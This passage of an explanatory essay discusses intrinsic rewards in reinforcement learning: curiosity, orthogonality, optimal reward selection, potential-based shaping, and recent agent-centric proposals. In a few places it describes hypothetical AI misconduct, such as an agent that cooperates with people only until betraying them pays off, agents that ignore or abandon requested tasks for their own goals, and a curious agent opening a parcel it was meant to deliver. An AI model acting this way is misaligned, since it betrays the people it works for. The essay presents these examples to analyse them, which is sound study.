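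An interactivity-seeker might fill its new computers with patterns that its predictor is continually learning to predict, and be no better at chess or chemistry than before. Its capacity would have grown enormously, making more external goals achievable in principle, but it would have no zero-shot competence at them. A knowledge-seeker would gain a much better model of the world from the same process, so the argument that instrumental convergence leads to general competence is considerably stronger for curiosity than for interactivity.

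### Competence in the service of someone else

Even if the agent becomes competent at nearly everything, it still has no reason to do what anyone else wants. This follows from what Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on its possible final goals. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. That skill can serve any end, so having more of it doesn't favour one over another.

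Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent agent might not discover what is morally right and feel moved to do it. Even if moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. He allows some exceptions to orthogonality. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The agent that keeps erasing what it has learned may be a mild case of the second exception.

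A superintelligent knowledge-seeker might therefore know many ways to deliver a parcel but never deliver one. It is competent at delivery in the sense that it could deliver the parcel if that were its goal. Someone who wants the parcel delivered has to make delivery serve the agent's goal or redirect the agent in some other way.

An interactivity-seeker might also become competent at external goals through trade. If it needed money for computers, it might take a job as a courier and be very good at it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a more optimistic argument from Waser, who claimed in 2008 that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are useful for most goals. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own model, agents trade only as long as they gain more from trading than from taking what they want. Bostrom similarly warns that an agent that calculates digits of π might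 cooperate with people for years, but would turn on them as soon as it expected that to yield more digits. The courier would likewise serve its customers well only while the wages were worth its time.

Orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Gallow notes that an agent trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggests that if curiosity, access to tools and stockpiles of resources regularly help an agent earn reward, training may also lead the agent to want them for their own sake. He calls these *convergent final goals*.

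Arbital contrasts humans with an ideal paperclip-maker, which would seek out facts only for their expected use in making paperclips. Natural selection seems to have given humans a separate desire to find things out, which motivates them to learn even when they foresee no use for the knowledge.

In the claim about motives, an agent starts with an intrinsic goal and acquires competence as a means to it. Ngo suggests the reverse order, in which an agent first becomes competent at external tasks and then develops intrinsic goals because they help with those tasks. If he is right, capable agents with intrinsic goals could be fairly common, but their competence would be poor evidence that intrinsic goals produce competence, because they learned the external tasks first. Their curiosity could also interfere with those tasks. An agent that explores only as a means will stop when exploring no longer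 helps, but one that has come to value exploration for its own sake may continue, for example by opening the parcel to see what is inside.

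## Designing intrinsic rewards to serve an external goal

A designer who wants parcels delivered can still use curiosity, by choosing an intrinsic reward based on how well it improves deliveries. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) models this choice on evolution, because natural selection favours urges such as curiosity for their effect on survival and reproduction.

### The optimal reward

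The framework separates the score that the designer cares about, called *fitness*, from the reward that the agent learns from. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward for an agent $A$ as

$$r^*_A=\arg\max_{r\in R_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here $R_A$ is the set of candidate rewards, $E$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$, and $h$ is everything that happens to the agent in that environment while it learns from reward $r$. $F(h)$ is the fitness of that lifetime. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average fitness. One of the candidates rewards fitness directly, so by definition the optimal reward does at least as well on average. Experiments are needed to find out when it does better.

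In one of their experiments, an agent lives for 10,000 steps in a three-by-three grid of cells with three dead-end corridors. There is a worm at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see the worm until it reaches the same cell. Fitness is the number of worms eaten, and the candidate rewards have the form

$$r=\beta_F\,\phi_F+\beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

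where $\phi_F$ is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second term is self-referential, because it depends on what the agent has done recently.

| Reward | $\beta_F$ | $\beta_c$ | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

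The agent plans with a learned model that doesn't track where it has already looked. After the agent eats its first worm, the model predicts another in the same place. But no worm can appear there until the agent has eaten one somewhere else, so an agent rewarded only for eating usually keeps going back and eats nothing more. The best reward makes the agent move from corridor to corridor. The agent still needs the small reward for eating, because otherwise it would eat only by accident.

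### Rewards that compensate for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that such gains come from the agent's limitations. They tested this in the same grid by letting the agent see the worm but limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that could plan eight or more steps ahead could always find a route to the worm, and no added reward did better than the reward for eating alone. An agent that couldn't plan at all acted at random whatever its reward. Between these extremes, the added reward helped a lot, sometimes at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

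Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never benefit from a reward that differs from the designer's. A reward also can't fully replace a missing ability. In longer runs of the task with hidden worms, the agent with the best added reward ate a worm about every 13 steps, while an agent that kept track of where it had already looked ate one about every 9.

The best reward depends on which limitation the agent has. In another world, the middle of the grid was a dark room with two cells that the agent couldn't tell apart, so its model was wrong there. An agent rewarded only for eating kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward included a large penalty for errors in the agent's model, which made the agent take the longer route around the room. This penalty is roughly the opposite of a curiosity reward for prediction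 error.

The researchers also tried a windy world, where a fan usually blew the agent back if it took the direct route. They then swapped the best rewards between the two worlds. The table shows worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

| Reward | Dark-room world | Windy world |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best for the dark-room world | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best for the windy world | 89.6 | 80.6 |
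| *Best agent that avoids the problem cells* | 90.3 | 82.6 |

So a reward selected in one world can work in another where the agent has a similar weakness. But the researchers built both worlds around a place that the agent models incorrectly and would do better to avoid.

### What a selected reward can prove

Singh and colleagues' other experiment shows the role of selection more clearly. An agent lived in a grid with two boxes. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps, and for the next 10,000 every closed box contained food. To eat, the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent had already learned to find and open boxes by the time the food appeared.

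Play clearly produced competence in that world. But agents with some of the other rewards kept both boxes open even more often, and they ate less because they didn't take the time to eat. The agents with the best reward played as much as was useful because the researchers had chosen that reward from 54,000 by comparing how much food the agents ate. Somebody who had picked one at random couldn't have expected the same result.

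A selected reward can also fail outside the environments where it was selected. Suppose each new worm in the corridor grid appeared where the last one had been, so that an agent could stay there and eat at every step. With the best reward from the original grid, the agent would receive 0.147 per step for eating and nothing for novelty, because it would be repeating the same action. If it instead moved around the grid and repeated each action only every 20 steps, it would receive 0.989 × (1 − 1/20), or about 0.94 per step, even if it never ate. The reward that raised fitness nearly 400-fold in the original grid would therefore lead the agent away from an unlimited supply of food.

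Barto argues that evolution can likewise give animals rewards that exploit features that stay the same over many generations, but not features that change from one generation to the next. In a simulation of birth and death, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) found that scarcer food and periodic changes in its location led to smaller evolved rewards for movement. The success of curiosity in animals is therefore weak evidence about interactivity, or about any other objective that was not selected for its results.

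Selection also requires somebody to measure fitness, so the external goal is present from the start. This is true even when the search happens within a single lifetime, as in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), where an algorithm gradually adjusts the agent's reward as the agent gains experience.

### Weighted sums, fading bonuses and pretraining

Designers who can't test thousands of rewards can combine an intrinsic reward with an external one in simpler ways, such as the weighted sum used for the corridor agent. The main danger of a permanent bonus is that it can keep drawing the agent away from the external goal. In the example with the stationary worm, the agent would stay with the food only if the weight on eating were more than 0.95 times the weight on novelty. That threshold depends on how much novelty the rest of the world offers, which a designer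 may not know in advance.

A fading bonus avoids this. If the weight on novelty fell by 1% per step, the tour would become less rewarding than the food after about 185 steps. But a bonus that fades on a fixed timetable may disappear before the agent finds the food. Designers can instead make the bonus for an action shrink each time the agent takes it. Sorg and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng that an agent with such a bonus catches up reasonably quickly with an ideal learner. Sorg's team also included one in the dark-room world. Their agent's model was poor everywhere at first, so a penalty for model errors could have discouraged it from learning anything.

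An exploration bonus that fades is a mistake if the agent should never stop exploring. When the worm moves each time the agent eats, losing the bonus removes the agent's incentive to search systematically. Sorg and colleagues point out that most theory about exploration bonuses concerns how quickly an agent settles on good behaviour, whereas in their corridors it is best never to settle.

Training an agent on an intrinsic reward first and on the task afterwards is the most abrupt way to fade out the intrinsic reward, which stops when task training begins. After that, the intrinsic reward can't distract the agent from the task. This method has worked well for some simulated bodies and in Craftax, but it doesn't help an agent that needs to explore during the task unless the designer adds a bonus again.

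### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Some bonuses can be permanent without changing which policy is best. Take the delivery robot in its row of three rooms, which earns 1 for reaching the study with the parcel and has a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the designer adds 0.5 each time it enters the kitchen, because the kitchen is on the way. If the robot goes straight to the study, its return is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. If it goes back and forth between the hall and the kitchen forever, its return is

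$$0.5+0.9^2\times0.5+0.9^4\times0.5+\dots\approx2.63$$

so the best policy is now never to deliver the parcel.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to prevent this, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the following bonus when the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

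If the kitchen has a potential of 0.5, and the hall and the end of the job have a potential of 0, the robot gets 0.45 for entering the kitchen and −0.5 for going back to the hall. The −0.5 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.45, and the round trip gains nothing. If the robot delivers the parcel, its return is 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, the same as without the bonus.

This works for any route because the intermediate potentials cancel:

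$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The total shaping reward depends only on the starting state $s_0$, provided that the potentials are bounded and the potential is zero once an episode is over. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

Curiosity doesn't fit this form, because it depends on what the agent has already learned as well as on where it is. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) unifies intrinsic motivation and reward shaping using *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (BAMDPs). In a BAMDP, the state includes what the agent has learned, so a policy is a complete learning procedure. If the potential depends on the agent's whole history $h$, the bonus becomes $\gamma\Phi(h')-\Phi(h)$. The same cancellation then applies, so the bonus doesn't change which learning procedure is best.

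For example, suppose the potential is 0 until the robot has seen the attic and 0.2 from then on. The robot gets 0.18 for its first visit and −0.02 at every later step. If it runs forever, the discounted penalties cancel the 0.18, so the discovery adds nothing to its total discounted reward. A robot that plans only one step ahead would count the 0.18 but not the later penalties, so the bonus could still draw it to the attic. A reward for information gain has no such offsetting penalties, so it can change the best policy, for instance by making it worthwhile to read a book of random digits before delivering a parcel.

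Singh and colleagues point out that these guarantees are less useful if the agent can't find the best policy. They cite Eric Wiewiora's result that potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. Experience eventually replaces those estimates. The corridor agent needed a lasting change in behaviour to make up for its poor model, so a bonus whose effect wears off would not have been enough.

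The guarantee also means that a potential-based bonus can't teach an ideal learner anything by itself. If the bonus is the only reward, every policy has the same return, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the learner has no reason to prefer one over another. To guide such a learner without external reward, an intrinsic objective must favour some behaviour over others, and some external goals will require behaviour that it disfavours.

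### Whether external reward is the right yardstick

The methods so far all evaluate an intrinsic reward by its effect on an external goal. Three recent papers argue, without training any agents, that this gives external reward too central a role.

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, argue that rewards for particular tasks produce specialists, and that most intrinsic rewards tie an agent too closely to its current environment. In their example from the game Minecraft, an agent that seeks control over its surroundings builds an excellent wooden fortress in a forest, which is of no use when it moves to a desert. They would prefer it to learn building techniques that work in both. They propose *representational empowerment*, which measures the agent's control over its own knowledge:

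$$\text{RepEmp}(Z)=\max_{\omega}\, I(Z';\,\omega\mid Z)$$

where $Z$ is the agent's library of knowledge, $\omega$ is a series of operations on it, such as combining two items, and $Z'$ is the resulting library.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with small programs for playing melodies. They estimate that a library with the programs "up" and "down" can become about 6 meaningfully different libraries, a score of 2.6 bits. One with "move" and "repeat" can become about 18, a score of 4.2 bits. A third library contains a neural network that can generate many kinds of melody. It has more possible variants, but many changes have unpredictable results, so it scores only 3.6 bits.

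The researchers estimated these numbers by hand and did not test whether the library with the highest score helps an agent learn new melodies faster. A library could also score well because it has many variants that are useless for any melody, just as a dial can give a robot high empowerment. Zhou and colleagues partly guard against this by considering a new program for the library only if it has already been useful in a task. The part of the agent that performs tasks still maximises external reward, so although their proposal changes how an agent prepares, external reward still helps decide which programs it keeps.

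Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how an agent could choose its own goals. His answer is that it should pick goals that are likely to turn out better than it expects. For a goal $g$, the agent maximises

$$U_g=V_g-\hat V_g$$

where $V_g$ is the return that the agent's policy would really achieve and $\hat V_g$ is the agent's current estimate of it. If the robot could achieve a return of 0.9 on deliveries but expects only 0.2, deliveries score 0.7. Once its estimate is correct they score zero, and it moves on. A goal that it rightly believes impossible also scores zero.

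Gershman supports this with studies of children's play. Most four- and five-year-olds who were told to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, but when invited to play, they tended to go for pencils that they had to jump for. He also suggests giving some weight $\alpha$ to the value itself, so that the agent doesn't lose all interest in what it does well:

$$\alpha V_g+(1-\alpha)U_g=V_g-(1-\alpha)\hat V_g$$

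With $\alpha=0.1$, deliveries that the robot has mastered would score 0.09. A new goal with a true value of 0.5 and an estimate of 0 would score 0.5, so the robot would stop delivering parcels to pursue it. Even if the robot became competent at many goals this way, it would have no reason to pursue one because somebody asked it to, as the orthogonality thesis would suggest.

The framework is also difficult to put into practice, because to choose a goal, the agent has to predict how much its own estimate is too low, and if it knew that, it could correct the estimate. Gershman acknowledges that the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm, and he leaves open which settings would make it work and whether it could handle a very large number of possible goals. One of his criteria for a good objective is that the agent should cover a broad range of goals. An experiment could measure this by giving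 the agent goals it hadn't chosen.

In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) argue that maximising reward isn't enough when an agent's current state doesn't contain everything relevant to what will happen next. People in this position tidy a desk before working or write an address in a notebook. These actions bring no immediate reward, and an agent that learns only from reward may take a very long time to discover that they help. The paper proposes a second drive, *coherence*, towards a good fit between the agent and its environment.

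To express this mathematically, Harutyunyan and colleagues replace ordinary numbers with complex numbers, which have a size and an angle, or *phase*. A feature of the environment, $\phi$, and the agent's weight for it, $w$, then combine as

$$w^*\phi=|w||\phi|\left[\cos(\theta_\phi-\theta_w)+i\sin(\theta_\phi-\theta_w)\right]$$

where $w^*$ is the complex conjugate of $w$, and $\theta_\phi$ and $\theta_w$ are the two phases. The real part is the value that the agent wants to increase, and the imaginary part represents its confusion. If both sizes are 1 and the phases differ by 60 degrees, the real part is 0.5 and the imaginary part about 0.87. When the phases match, the real part is 1 and the confusion disappears.

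Harutyunyan and colleagues leave the algorithms for later work, so nobody can yet say whether an agent built this way would learn to keep a notebook. The definition also seems to allow a shortcut. An agent can learn its features as well as its weights, so it might align their phases without understanding its environment any better. The corridor agent also weakens the argument that another principle is necessary, because it was in exactly the situation they describe. Its observations didn't show where it had already looked, yet an added reward, which Singh and colleagues chose for its effect on eating, made up for much of what was missing. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that coherent behaviour should end up maximising reward, so external reward could still be used to test their proposal.
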